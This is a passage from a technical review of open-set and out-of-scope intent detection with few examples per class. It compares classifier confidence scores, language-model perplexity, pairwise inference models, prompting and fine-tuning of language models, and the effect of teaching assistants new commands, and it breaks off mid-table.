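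Zhang and colleagues tested whether shared words cause classifiers to mistake unseen intents for known ones. For the most confused pairs of intents, they found the five words the two intents shared most often and masked them in the unseen queries. For "bill due" and "bill balance", these were "bill", "pay", "need", "know" and "due". RoBERTa still misclassified most of the confused pairs. One masked query retained little more than "what day" and "my water", yet the classifier labelled it "bill balance" with a confidence of 0.84.

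This suggests that the overlap goes beyond individual words, but the test has a weakness. A sentence with half its words missing resembles nothing in the training data, so the high confidence may be a separate failure. In another example, the classifier assigned a masked request to improve a credit score to "credit limit change" rather than "credit score", so masking had apparently replaced the original confusion with a new one.

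Li and colleagues argue generally that these scores can fail because the classifier lacks features that distinguish a new class from the known ones. Rejection requires deciding whether an input comes from a different distribution, but feature-based scores measure how far the input is from the training data in feature space, and logit-based scores measure how uncertain the classifier is between known labels. Neither score necessarily changes when the class is new. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks to about 95% accuracy, then tested it on photographs of dogs. Dogs share the features that distinguish cats from vehicles, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of only 53.7%.

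A score can also fail when the features do distinguish unseen classes from known ones. Li and colleagues took classifiers trained on ImageNet and computed the principal components of their features, which are the directions of greatest variation. They then kept the number of components that worked best for each set of unseen images. This raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than ten points on average, but the best components for one set made detection of the others worse. A developer who has no examples of unseen inputs therefore can't know which components to keep.

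Moving the covariance matrix towards the identity matrix similarly gave a worse model of the known features but steadily improved detection of unseen classes. This shrinkage may therefore help the Mahalanobis score for reasons other than a shortage of examples.

To estimate how much error is unavoidable, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both known and unseen images. Even with the largest encoder they tested, its AUROC on a difficult set of ImageNet classes was more than five points below perfect. They call this error irreducible for any score based on those features, but that claim is slightly too strong because a nonlinear classifier might separate the classes better. The result suggests that very large encoders retain most of the relevant information, and that much of the remaining problem is how to use it.

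Li and colleagues' conclusion that the whole enterprise is misspecified goes further than the few-shot text results support. With five examples per class, RoBERTa rejected 78% of banking queries from unseen classes and wrongly rejected about 15% of those from known classes, so its features for the two groups did not overlap completely. A pretrained encoder can already represent the difference between a date and an amount, and brief training may not erase that difference. Li and colleagues' text evidence also comes from only one model, and their appendix reports that it accepted 83% to 88% of QNLI inputs, while the main text reports 92%.

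### Stronger encoders

A stronger encoder should help if missing features are the problem. Li and colleagues compared 54 image models and found that those with higher accuracy on known classes generally had a higher AUROC for detecting unseen ones. Zhang and colleagues also found that RoBERTa usually did better than the weaker encoders on both near and far queries.

But Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, found that a stronger encoder can also increase confident acceptance of near unseen classes. Their evidence comes entirely from images. They divided 100 aircraft variants into 50 known and 50 unseen classes, and replaced an older encoder, ResNet50, with a stronger one, DINOv2. They then measured the fraction each system accepted among unseen images with a confidence of at least 0.9.

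| Score | Encoder | Known images accepted with the right label | Confident unseen images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | ResNet50 | 10.1% | 48.4% |
| MSP | DINOv2 | 49.5% | 86.9% |
| Energy | ResNet50 | 20.4% | 92.8% |
| Energy | DINOv2 | 66.7% | 98.2% |

The comparison uses each system's default threshold, so the stronger encoder's threshold may have been more lenient. The last column also covers a different group of images for each encoder. For MSP the measure is partly circular, since any threshold at or below 0.9 accepts every image with a confidence of 0.9 or more. The experiment therefore shows that a better encoder does not make a default threshold safe, but not that the encoder is worse at ranking unseen classes that are close to the known ones.

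Chen and colleagues address this problem by checking whether there is enough evidence to assign the input to the predicted class. Among other things, they check whether the input is close to training examples of that class and clearly closer to them than to those of any other class. The weakest check determines this part of the score, so a good result on one cannot compensate for a bad result on another. They combine this part with a measure of how poorly the main directions of the known features describe the input.

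When both systems rejected 69.8% of known aircraft images, the new score accepted 7.1% of the unseen images that were classified with high confidence, and MSP accepted 32.6%. On a bird dataset, when both rejected 41.1% of known images, the new score accepted 19.8% and MSP accepted 26.1%. But over all unseen birds, including those with low confidence, MSP accepted fewer (9.7% compared with 11.6%). The method also uses neighbours within each class, so five examples per class would give it few neighbours to use. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot separate classes whose features fully overlap.

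### The likelihood of the text

A language model offers a density score that does not depend on a classifier's features. It estimates the probability of each word from the words before it, and adding the logarithms gives the log-likelihood of a text with T words:

log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂|x₁) + … + log p(x_T|x₁, …, x_{T−1}).

If the model has been trained on the known-class texts, a low likelihood for a new text is a reason to reject it. Models usually work with word fragments rather than whole words, but the calculation is the same.

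The sum penalises long texts. A four-word query in which every word has a probability of 0.1 has a log-likelihood of −9.2. A 20-word query in which every word has a probability of 0.2 scores −32.2, although each of its words is more predictable. Perplexity removes this effect by averaging over the words:

perplexity = exp(−log p(x) / T).

The short query now has a perplexity of 10, and the long one has a perplexity of 5. High perplexity is a reason to reject a query.

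Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, show how much text length affects density-based scores. They trained a language model on IMDB film reviews, which are a paragraph long, and tried to detect SST-2 film reviews, which are one or two sentences. The AUROC was close to zero with log-likelihood, because the shorter SST-2 reviews scored as more likely, but 96.9% with perplexity, which adjusts for length.

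Their main comparison separates changes in style or domain from changes in class. Suppose a text has semantic features s, which depend on the class y, and background features b, which don't. If the two are independent within each class, Bayes' rule gives

p(y|x) ∝ p(y) · p(s|y) · p(b).

The last factor is the same for every class, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalised. A change in background therefore does not affect a perfect classifier's output or the MSP computed from it. A language model, however, responds to both kinds of feature.

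Arora and colleagues tested this on 14 pairs of datasets, using perplexity from GPT-2 and MSP from RoBERTa. Both models were trained on the familiar dataset in each pair. The table gives AUROC for five of the pairs.

| Familiar texts | Unfamiliar texts | What changes | Perplexity | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film reviews | Yelp business reviews | domain | 98.7% | 57.5% |
| IMDB film reviews | Yelp business reviews | domain | 77.9% | 67.1% |
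| SNLI sentence pairs | MNLI sentence pairs | genre | 96.7% | 75.6% |
| News, 5 subjects | News, 36 other subjects | class | 60.2% | 78.9% |
| Wikipedia, 4 classes | Wikipedia, 10 other classes | class | 75.4% | 88.8% |

MSP did better than perplexity on both pairs in which the class changed, while perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 pairs in which the style or domain changed. Two pairs are a small sample, and both had large training sets. A larger version of RoBERTa performed about the same as the smaller one on the news subjects.

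Perplexity's ability to detect differences in style is also not necessarily useful. The classifier trained on SST-2 film reviews labelled 94.4% of the Yelp reviews correctly, slightly more than the 93.8% it labelled correctly in its own test set. Rejecting the Yelp reviews would therefore discard correct answers. A bank that used perplexity might likewise reject a customer's message that reports a lost card in slang, and accept an ordinary, well-phrased question about an intent that its assistant does not cover.

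Whether a feature is semantic or background depends on which classes are known. If the known classes include "bill balance" but not "bill due", the difference between an amount and a date is effectively background, so it may not affect MSP, just as a change of style doesn't. It could affect a language model's score, because the model has to predict every word, but that score would also reflect everything else that makes a sentence more or less probable.

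Li and colleagues illustrate this problem with a dataset of 1,000 dog breeds and ten cat breeds. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, an accurate density model gives a typical dog a likelihood 100 times lower than a typical cat's, although both are known. An intent that customers express in many different ways could get low likelihoods for the same reason.

Perplexity also fails on repetitive text. Arora and colleagues appended "and true is true" five times to sentence pairs and used the results as the unfamiliar texts. Perplexity had an AUROC of 19.6%, far worse than chance, because the repeated phrase was easy for the model to predict.

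### Dividing by a background model

Gangal and colleagues tried to remove these surface effects with a likelihood ratio. They trained one language model M on the known-class sentences and a second, background model B on copies in which they had replaced about half the words at random. The score is

log ratio = log p_M(x) − log p_B(x),

and a low value is a reason to reject. The background model should still learn which words are common, but it learns much less about how words combine in genuine requests. Subtracting its log-likelihood should therefore cancel the effect of common words.

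Suppose a genuine request with unusual words has log-likelihoods of −20 under M and −32 under B, and an unseen-class query with common words has −18 and −22. Likelihood under M alone ranks the unseen-class query as more familiar. The log ratios are 12 and 4, which puts the genuine request first.

Gangal and colleagues tested this on ROSTD, for which annotators wrote 4,590 out-of-domain sentences such as "fix a pot of coffee", and on SNIPS with some intents held out. They also tried a generative classifier, which learns p(x|y) for each intent and sums these, weighted by how common each intent is, to get p(x). In the table, "frequency" means the random replacement words were drawn in proportion to their frequency, and "square root" means in proportion to its square root. The figures are AUROC, and the SNIPS column is for the 75% known-class share.

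| Score | ROSTD | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 70.8% | 93.5% |
| Language model, plain likelihood | 95.4% | 81.7% |
| Language model, ratio (frequency) | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| Language model, ratio (square root) | 96.4% | 92.7% |
| Generative classifier, plain likelihood | 97.4% | 85.2% |
| Generative classifier, ratio (frequency) | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Generative classifier, ratio (square root) | 98.2% | 94.2% |

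The likelihood ratio made a large difference on SNIPS, where the held-out intents come from the same collection as the known ones. On ROSTD, plain likelihood was already good and the ratio sometimes made it worse, although Gangal and colleagues state that ratios always do better. SNIPS intents come from different domains, so neither dataset tests unseen classes as close to the known ones as "bill due" is.

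The ratio resembles the density ratio in the optimal rule of Narasimhan and colleagues, with the background model representing the unseen classes. But sentences with random substitutions are poor approximations of a fluent question about a bill's due date. The language models were also trained on thousands of sentences (30,521 for ROSTD), and 95 would be far too few to train one from scratch.

### Comparing the query with every example

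Zhang, Hashimoto, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Discriminative Nearest Neighbor Few-Shot Intent Detection by Transferring Natural Language Inference*, replace the classifier with a model that decides whether two sentences have the same intent. The encoder reads the query u and a training example e together and produces one vector h(u, e). The score for the pair is

S(u, e) = σ(w · h(u, e) + b),

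where σ converts any number into a value between zero and one. The system computes this for every training example, takes the highest score, and either returns that example's label or rejects the query if the score is below a threshold.

A model that reads two sentences together can compare their words directly, whereas an ordinary feature vector summarises the query before any comparison. Pairing also produces more training data. N classes with K examples each give N·K·(K − 1) ordered pairs with the same intent and K²·N·(N − 1) with different intents. For example, fifteen intents with five examples each provide 75 sentences but 300 matching pairs and 5,250 non-matching ones.

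The model first trains on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. This is a plausible solution to the missing-features problem, because the extra data contains distinctions that the known intents may never require. For example, one non-matching pair in that data is "It's Sunday, what channel is this?" and "It's Sunday, can you change the channel?" The two sentences share a topic but make different requests, as with "bill balance" and "bill due".

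The table compares this method with an ordinary RoBERTa classifier on CLINC150. Each cell gives accuracy on known classes, followed by recall on out-of-scope queries.

| Known classes | Method | 5 shots | 10 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 banking intents | classifier | 79.7%, 93.3% | 85.2%, 93.3% |
| 15 banking intents | pairwise, no inference data | 83.4%, 93.2% | 89.6%, 92.1% |
| 15 banking intents | pairwise | 88.6%, 94.7% | 91.2%, 94.8% |
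| All 150 intents | classifier | 77.7%, 91.9% | 83.2%, 92.9% |
| All 150 intents | pairwise | 84.9%, 90.1% | 91.6%, 83.0% |

On the banking intents, the pairwise model with five examples per class nearly matched a classifier with 50 examples per class, whose accuracy was 90.0% and recall 93.3%. The inference data accounted for more than half of the five-shot gain in accuracy. Accuracy also rose with all 150 intents, but going from five to ten examples per class increased the false acceptance rate from 9.9% to 17.0% because the model became more confident in its matches.

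All the out-of-scope queries in this experiment come from CLINC150, and most of them are far queries. The higher accuracy is indirect evidence that the method separates similar intents better. But "bill due" and "bill balance" were both known, so it does not show that the model would reject "bill due" if it had examples only of "bill balance". The 2021 experiments with near queries reused the pairwise project's public code, but no result is reported for the pairwise model. They also tested two contrastive training methods, neither of which brought a promising improvement on near or far queries.

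The method is slow because it runs the encoder once per training example for every query. On one GPU, a query took 73 milliseconds with 75 banking examples, 697 milliseconds with 750 examples from all 150 intents, and 1,498 milliseconds with 1,500 examples.

A faster version first uses separately computed sentence vectors to find the 20 closest examples, then applies the pairwise model only to those. With ten examples for each of the 150 intents, this reduced the time to 41 milliseconds. Accuracy was almost unchanged at 91.2%, and recall was two points higher at 85.1%. Using the sentence vectors alone took 19 milliseconds, but accuracy fell to 86.9% and recall to 82.3%.

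## Generative language models given four to sixteen examples per class

A generative language model writes its answer as text, so it can reject an input by answering "none of these" instead of comparing a score to a threshold. Whether it does so depends on its training and prompt.

Singh and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *Few-Shot Open-Set Classification via Reasoning-Aware Decomposition*, tested this with Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from 2024 with about three billion parameters. They gave it 4, 8 or 16 examples per class in three tasks. In MultiNERD, the model identifies what kind of thing a marked word or name in a sentence is, such as a person, plant or vehicle. In GoEmotion, it identifies which emotion a comment expresses. For each of these two tasks, they sampled ten classes, treated three, four or five as known, and used the rest as unseen.

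The third task used CLINC150, with its ten domains rather than its 150 intents as the known classes, and 100 of its out-of-scope queries as unseen inputs. A domain such as banking covers 15 intents, so four examples per domain leave at least 11 intents without an example.

Singh and Yannakoudakis compared fine-tuning, prompted reasoning, and their own method, W-GFN. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights until the model produces the right labels for the training examples. Prompted reasoning keeps the weights fixed and uses a prompt that includes the examples and instructions to think step by step and reply "None of these" if no class fits. W-GFN scores explanations that the model writes.

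The table gives F1 (%) on known classes, followed by F1 on unseen inputs. The entity and emotion figures are averages over nine sets of known classes.

| Task | Examples per class | Fine-tuning | Prompted reasoning | W-GFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | 4 | 52, 4 | 40, 49 | 54, 57 |
| Entities | 8 | 56, 5 | 41, 49 | 65, 57 |
| Entities | 16 | 58, 4 | 42, 45 | 66, 56 |
| Emotions | 4 | 33, 0 | 29, 41 | 45, 50 |
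| Emotions | 8 | 40, 1 | 29, 26 | 49, 53 |
| Emotions | 16 | 40, 1 | 28, 17 | 49, 47 |
| CLINC150 domains | 4 | 54, 0 | 41, 25 | 50, 26 |
| CLINC150 domains | 8 | 63, 0 | 47, 21 | 55, 30 |
| CLINC150 domains | 16 | 64, 0 | 52, 19 | 60, 26 |

On CLINC150, fine-tuning with more examples raised F1 on known classes from 54% to 64%, while F1 on out-of-scope queries stayed at zero. A developer who looked only at the known classes would choose fine-tuning, even though it rejected none of the out-of-scope queries.

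The other two methods also perform poorly. If precision counts wrongly rejected known-class inputs as errors, as it usually does, rejecting every CLINC150 query would give an F1 of 29% on unseen inputs, which is better than prompted reasoning at every sample size and about the same as W-GFN. On entities and emotions, rejecting everything would give an average F1 of 75%, higher than any method in the table.

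The results are probably also optimistic. Singh and Yannakoudakis tuned all three methods on ten labelled validation examples per class, including the unseen classes for entities and emotions. With three known classes and four examples of each, the model had 12 training examples but 100 validation examples.

### Why fine-tuning removes "none of these"

The zero on CLINC150 is another form of the softmax problem. A language model also uses softmax, but over its whole vocabulary, so "None of these" has some probability before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning removes that probability because every training answer is a known label.

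Treat each answer as a single token, and suppose the model gives "Class A" a probability of 0.6, "Class B" 0.3 and "None of these" 0.1 for a query from class A. The cross-entropy loss is −log 0.6, or 0.51. Moving the 0.1 to "Class A" lowers the loss to 0.36. In general, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logit of a wrong answer equals that answer's probability:

∂loss/∂v_none = p_none.

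This is always positive, so each training step pushes the logit of "None of these" down. With ten domains, increasing the examples per domain from four to sixteen raises the number of such answers from 40 to 160, which helps the model tell the domains apart but does not train it to reject anything. A model that fitted this data perfectly would give "None of these" a probability of zero for every input, just as the perfect classifier in the counterexample of Narasimhan and colleagues loses the unseen class's share.

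This concerns the model's written answers. Singh and Yannakoudakis did not put a threshold on the fine-tuned model's probabilities, and the probability of its chosen label might still have been lower for inputs from unseen classes than for inputs from known ones. The only encoder classifier they report, a BERT model trained on the full emotion dataset, had an average F1 of 65% on the sampled classes. They give no results for how well it rejects inputs from unseen classes, so the experiment does not show whether a small language model rejects them better or worse than BERT with an energy score.

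Prompted reasoning avoids the problem in the weights, but the prompt may create a weaker version of it because every example ends with a known label. On emotions, F1 on unseen inputs fell from 41% with four examples per class to 17% with sixteen, while F1 on known classes hardly changed. Singh and Yannakoudakis attribute a similar decline in one set of emotions to memorisation and noisier examples. The repeated known labels in the prompt could be another cause, although F1 on unseen inputs fell much less on entities, from 49% to 45%.

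### Letters in place of class names

In these experiments, the prompt used labels such as "Class A" and "Class M" instead of real class names, so the model had to work out what the examples in each class had in common. With real names, a model that already knows what "plant" means could classify many inputs without learning from the examples.

A preliminary test suggests that small models rely on class names. Singh and Yannakoudakis gave four models, with 2 to 13 billion parameters, eight examples for each of four entity classes. All the models did well when the classes had their real names and much worse when letters replaced those names, especially on unseen classes.

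Using letters as labels makes the task more like an ordinary classifier's, where "lost card" is only a position in a list. But a bank would normally give a language model the real names of its intents, so results with letters probably understate how well the model would label customers' requests.

Any answer outside the list of known classes counted as a correct rejection of an unseen input, whether the model replied "None of these" or invented a "Class N". Singh and Yannakoudakis acknowledge that this inflates F1 on unseen inputs and treat the results as an upper bound. The rule is too lenient to test whether the model recognises an unfamiliar input, because a randomly chosen letter can count as correct. It would be reasonable in a deployed assistant, where the software could treat any unlisted answer as a rejection.

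The leniency can help only fine-tuning and prompted reasoning. W-GFN cannot invent a label, because it scores the known labels and rejects the input if none stands out, so the results may slightly understate its lead on unseen inputs. Fine-tuning scored zero even with the leniency, because the model did not produce even a wrong letter for an out-of-scope query.

A later comparison used real names and marked answers more strictly, counting only "None of these" as a rejection. The table shows F1 with four examples per class, first on known classes and then on unseen inputs.

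| Known classes | Labels | Fine-tuning | Prompted reasoning | W-GFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, plant, vehicle | letters | 49, 2 | 32, 64 | 50, 58 |
| Person, plant, vehicle | names | 57, 0 | 75, 40 | 80, 88 |
| Fear, love, gratitude | letters | 38, 0 | 34, 59 | 48, 64 |
| Fear, love, gratitude | names | 50, 1 | 46, 48 | 58, 57 |

Labeling classes with their names instead of letters improved F1 on known classes for every method, most of all for prompted reasoning on entities. It did not improve fine-tuning's results on inputs from unseen classes, so the letter labels were not the reason fine-tuning failed on them.

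For prompted reasoning, F1 on unseen inputs fell when the classes had names, which seems to contradict the preliminary test. The scoring rule probably explains much of the drop. Singh and Yannakoudakis noticed that the model often answered with an emotion that was not on the list, such as surprise, instead of "None of these". The strict rule counts such an answer as an error, while the lenient rule would count it as a correct rejection.

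### One sentence in the prompt

Prompted reasoning depended heavily on a hint in the prompt that some inputs might fit no class. Singh and Yannakoudakis repeated the experiment without this hint on both the 3B model and Llama 3.3 70B. The table gives F1 (%) on unseen inputs with eight examples per class, again with letters as labels.

| Known classes | 3B, no hint | 3B, hint | W-GFN (3B) | 70B, no hint | 70B, hint |
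|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear, love, gratitude | 10 | 40 | 60 | 25 | 76 |
| Admiration, gratitude, anger, fear | 11 | 29 | 50 | 15 | 51 |
| Remorse, love, sadness, admiration, gratitude | 14 | 21 | 63 | 37 | 76 |
| Disease, food, cosmos, location | 9 | 36 | 55 | 68 | 93 |
| CLINC150 domains | 0 | 21 | 30 | 17 | 45 |

The hint barely changed performance on the known classes. On CLINC150, adding it moved F1 on those classes from 49% to 47% for the 3B model and from 78% to 80% for the 70B model. Without the hint, the prompt is only a request to name the input's class, so a model that names one is following its instructions. The zero therefore reflects the prompt more than the model's ability to recognise an out-of-scope query.

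W-GFN, which needs no hint, beat the 70B model in four of the five rows when the 70B model had no hint either. With the hint, the 70B model beat W-GFN in all five, though by only one point in the second row. So using a larger model with one extra sentence improved rejection more than specially training the small model.

The two Llama models date from 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced them. The F1 figures for prompting, the size of the hint's effect and W-GFN's standing against a large model are therefore out of date, and the improvement from 3B to 70B is a reason to expect current models to do better. The failure of fine-tuning is less likely to be outdated, because it results from training data that contains only known labels. A stronger model may reject more often before fine-tuning, but the same training would still reduce that tendency.

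The wording of the hint also matters. In *Prompting for the Unknown*, Grote, Hariharan and Weinhardt (2026) compared two versions on BANKING77, CLINC150 and HWU64, another set of assistant queries, with five examples per class and 20% of the classes unseen. One version asked for the query's class, or "unknown" if the model was unsure. The other asked only whether the query was an outlier, so getting the class as well takes a separate prompt.

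Across four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, the "if unsure" version had higher precision on unseen inputs, and the outright question had higher recall and F1. Asking about outliers makes the model reject more, which resembles moving a threshold. Grote and colleagues suggest that the question also directs the model's attention to what makes a query different. Adding five examples of other unseen classes to the "if unsure" prompt made little difference on average.

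The prompts contained only the five labelled examples most similar to the query, so they did not cover all the known classes. A query from a known class could look unknown because the search had retrieved no example of its class. The models tested, which include Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, are also no longer current.

Grote and colleagues also compared the language models with three conventional few-shot classifiers that rejected inputs below a probability threshold. The two groups performed similarly overall, but their errors differed. Grote and colleagues took a majority vote within each group and measured the correlation between the two groups' errors, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means identical errors. It was 0.50 on known classes and only 0.14 on unseen ones.

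A bank could use this by rejecting a query when either system rejects it. If each system accepted 30% of unseen-class queries and their errors had a correlation of 0.14, both would accept about 12%:

0.3² + 0.14 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.119.

With a correlation of 0.50, the figure would be about 20%. The combination would also reject more genuine requests, so its benefit depends on how many of them each system rejects alone.

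### Scoring sampled explanations

A generative flow network learns to produce sequences with probabilities proportional to a reward. Singh and Yannakoudakis use a Wasserstein generative flow network (W-GFN) to judge how well a short explanation of an input fits each known label.

Suppose the input is the name "James Wyatt" in a sentence about the extension of a building, and Class A contains people. During training, the 3B model writes some explanations that describe what the examples of the correct class have in common, such as "names of people", and others that describe only the input, such as "a British architect who designed many buildings". It writes 72 explanations of at most 15 tokens each for every training input. The system then pairs every explanation with every known label. Pairings with Class A are correct, and those with Class M or Class O are incorrect.

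A second model, the scoring model, trains on these pairings. Its reward comes from the probability that the original model gives each sequence, but correct pairings get a penalty. It may seem odd to penalise the correct pairings, but Singh and Yannakoudakis found that raising their reward made training unstable. The penalty works equally well as a marker, because the system afterwards looks at the difference between the two models:

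δ = log p_original − log p_scoring.

If the original model gives a correct pairing a log-probability of −12 and the scoring model gives it −30, δ is 18. If they give an incorrect pairing −14 and −15, respectively, δ is 1. A high δ suggests that the label fits the explanation.

The penalty increases from the first token of the explanation to the last. For a 15-token explanation with a maximum penalty of 80, it rises from about 5 to 80. In a test on one set of four entity classes, this gradual penalty gave a validation accuracy of 77%, compared with at most 45% for a constant penalty.

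The system also models how δ behaves when a label does not fit. It calculates δ token by token for deliberately wrong pairings and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model of curves, to the results for each class. For a new input, the original model generates nine explanations, and the system pairs each one with every known label. It then uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each resulting curve is from the pattern of wrong pairings. In one example, the divergence was 17 for a class that did not fit and 72 for one that did.

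The system accepts a label only if its divergence stands out from those of the other classes, with a Z-score of at least 3.5. If no label stands out, that explanation counts as a vote to reject, and the majority of the nine votes decides. An ordinary Z-score, based on the mean and standard deviation, could never reach this cut-off, because it can't exceed about 1.4 with three classes or 3 with ten. Singh and Yannakoudakis describe their version as centred on the median, and its measure of spread presumably also resists outliers.

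The decision rule can therefore reject an input even if the model has not learned to write "None of these". But the wrong pairings all come from known classes, so they still provide no evidence about unseen ones. The method also fails when an explanation fits several classes. For the word "endemic" in a sentence about an infection, the model's explanation described a region where a disease is always present, which fits both "location" and "disease".

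W-GFN beat prompted reasoning on unseen inputs in 20 of 27 combinations of entity classes and sample sizes, and in 26 of 27 for emotions. On CLINC150 it led by 1 to 9 points, and fine-tuning did better on known classes at every sample size.

Training W-GFN took between 30 minutes and 24 hours on one GPU. Each new set of known classes needs its own scoring model, so a bank that added an intent would have to train again. Classifying an input took 5 to 8 seconds and 7 GB of GPU memory, compared with at least a minute and 150 GB for the 70B model. The pairwise method of Zhang and colleagues was much faster than either, taking 73 milliseconds with 75 examples.

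### Practising "unknown" on known classes

A more direct remedy is to include "unknown" among the training answers. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Known*, do this without any texts from outside the known classes. Their system, UnLLM, trains a language model with prompts that list only some of the known labels. The correct answer is the input's label if it is on the list, and "unknown" otherwise.

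In the training data for the bank's assistant, one prompt might list the labels "lost card" and "link card" with a customer's question about a reversed top-up. The correct answer is "unknown", but if the list included "reversed top-up", that label would be correct for the same question. Because the answer depends on the list, the model can't fit the training data by memorising one label per sentence and has to compare the input with the labels offered.

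This produces many training prompts from a few sentences. With 19 banking intents, there are 92,378 possible lists of ten, and a given sentence's label is missing from 9/19 of them. But five examples per intent give only 95 different sentences, and repeating them with new lists does not add new ways of phrasing a request.

UnLLM combines these prompts with changes to the model's internal representations, its logits and how it reaches a decision at test time. Chen, Qin and colleagues report that it consistently outperformed the best earlier methods on six benchmarks. *BOLT* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, compared 15 open-set methods on 12 datasets and found a need for methods like UnLLM. Most of the methods tested overfitted their training data and generalised poorly to unseen classes, but the team's own lightweight variants based on language models looked promising.

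The lists do not remove the theoretical problem entirely. If S is the set of labels in the prompt, a model that fits the training data perfectly learns

P(unknown | x, S) = 1 − the sum of P_in(i|x) over the labels i in S.

Input A from the counterexample most probably belongs to the unseen class, but its probabilities for the two known classes are 0.80 for class 1 and 0.20 for class 2. The probability of "unknown" is 0.80 when the prompt lists only class 2 and 0.20 when it lists only class 1. In use, the prompt lists both classes, and the formula gives "unknown" a probability of zero.

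UnLLM can therefore reject unseen inputs only if the model learns a more general rule than the formula, namely to answer "unknown" whenever no label on the list fits. A pretrained language model may well learn this rule, because pretraining already captures some of the meaning of "lost card". But nothing in the training data requires the model to follow the rule when every known label is on the list, and it could also learn to associate "unknown" with short lists.

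Unseen classes close to the known ones are likely to remain the hardest to reject. Every example used as an "unknown" in training comes from another known class, so the model learns to distinguish "bill balance" from "pay bill", but not from "bill due" if that intent has no examples. To distinguish "bill balance" from "bill due", the model must still rely on what it learned before it saw any of the bank's examples.

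## A voice assistant taught new commands from five examples

A voice assistant already in use has learned its original intents from hundreds or thousands of sentences, but its owner adds a few personal commands with only a handful of examples each. For example, the owner might teach it that "movie night" means dimming the lights. The assistant should learn that command and still reject a visitor's question that fits none of its intents, old or new.

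In *Does Personalization Break Trust?*, Prajapati and Pushp (2026) measured how teaching a model new intents affects its ability to reject unseen ones. They trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT with 66 million parameters, on the original intents of five datasets. They then taught it new intents from five examples each, and repeated the procedure with five random seeds.

The second stage used low-rank adaptation, which freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA instead of W. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the method to reduce the computing resources needed to fine-tune very large models. An attention matrix in DistilBERT has 768 × 768 = 589,824 weights, but B with eight columns and A with eight rows have only 12,288 weights to train between them. The classifier also gained a row of weights for each new intent, while the rows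 for the original intents stayed fixed.

On CLINC150, the assistant first learned 145 intents, then learned five more in a second stage from five sentences each, 25 in total. The unseen inputs were out-of-scope queries written for that purpose and included in the dataset, while the other four datasets used held-out intents. SNIPS has only seven intents, of which four were original, two were new and one was unseen.

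### Rejection before and after

The table shows the AUROC of MSP before and after the assistant learned the new intents. The last two columns show how many falsely accepted queries received a new intent as their label, and how many would have if the labels had been spread evenly over all known intents.

| Dataset | AUROC before | AUROC after | False acceptances labelled as new intents | Expected by chance |
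|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 96.4% | 88.6% | 68.1% | 3.3% |
| BANKING77 | 87.3% | 80.6% | 53.5% | 7.7% |
| HWU64 | 86.6% | 76.9% | 55.0% | 9.3% |
| SNIPS | 94.5% | 68.7% | 89.6% | 33.3% |
| MASSIVE (assistant queries) | 84.2% | 78.7% | 32.0% | 9.8% |

AUROC fell on every dataset, and the 95% confidence intervals for the drop all exclude zero. Prajapati and Pushp calculated these intervals with a multiplier of 1.96, which suits large samples, but the intervals still exclude zero with 2.78, the appropriate value for five seeds.

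The fall was largest on SNIPS, perhaps because two new intents are a big change for a classifier with only four known ones. When only one intent is unseen, the SNIPS result also depends heavily on which one it is.

When Prajapati and Pushp trained all the encoder's weights on the new examples, MSP kept a higher AUROC on every dataset than it did with low-rank adaptation, including 94.7% on CLINC150 and 86.1% on SNIPS. But they used a learning rate 50 times lower for full training, which may explain the difference, rather than low-rank adaptation itself.

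### Why new commands attract unseen queries

On CLINC150, 68% of false acceptances went to five of the 150 intents, probably because every sentence in the second training stage was labeled with a new intent. Cross-entropy loss lowers the logit of each wrong intent, so every step in that stage lowered the original intents' logits and raised the sum of the new intents' logits.

Suppose an assistant has three original intents and learns one new command, whose logit is 5 for almost any input. The table shows how this affects two queries if their other logits stay the same.

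| Query | Original logits | MSP before | MSP after | Energy before | Energy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known, original intent | 6, 1, 1 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| Unseen | 2, 1.5, 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 2.8 | 5.1 |

MSP now ranks the unseen query above the known one, and the classifier labels the unseen query as the new command. The energy score still ranks the two queries correctly, but the gap between their scores has shrunk from 3.2 to 1.2.

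Image classifiers that learn classes in batches behave similarly. Miao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *OpenCIL*, found that they assigned images from unseen classes to the newest classes with high confidence, and often gave images from older classes less confidence than images from unseen ones. The classifiers had many images of each new class and only a small stored sample of the old ones, so the bias towards new classes does not require a shortage of new examples.

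### A new threshold leaves the order unchanged

One fix Prajapati and Pushp tested was to choose a new threshold after the assistant had learned the new commands. They adapted this idea from *Continual Calibration* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026), where it worked well for a different purpose.

Shihab and colleagues fine-tuned language models on one task after another. For each input, they used a threshold to select a set of possible labels meant to include the correct one 90% of the time. In one case, training on a sentiment task cut the actual rate on an unrelated task from 87% to 34%, although accuracy on that task changed by only two points. In another series of tasks, the rate fell by 33.1 points with the old thresholds, but by only 1.8 points when the researchers refitted a threshold for each task on 200 held-out examples.

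Every input in those experiments had a correct label among the known ones. The goal depended only on how many correct labels passed the cut-off, and a cut-off can always be set so that about 90% of them pass. Rejecting inputs from unseen classes also requires them to score differently from known inputs.

Six invented queries show the difference. Low MSP and high Mahalanobis scores are reasons to reject.

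| Query | MSP before | MSP after | Mahalanobis after |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, known | 0.96 | 0.90 | 12 |
| b, known | 0.92 | 0.74 | 15 |
| c, known | 0.85 | 0.62 | 20 |
| d, unseen | 0.70 | 0.95 | 45 |
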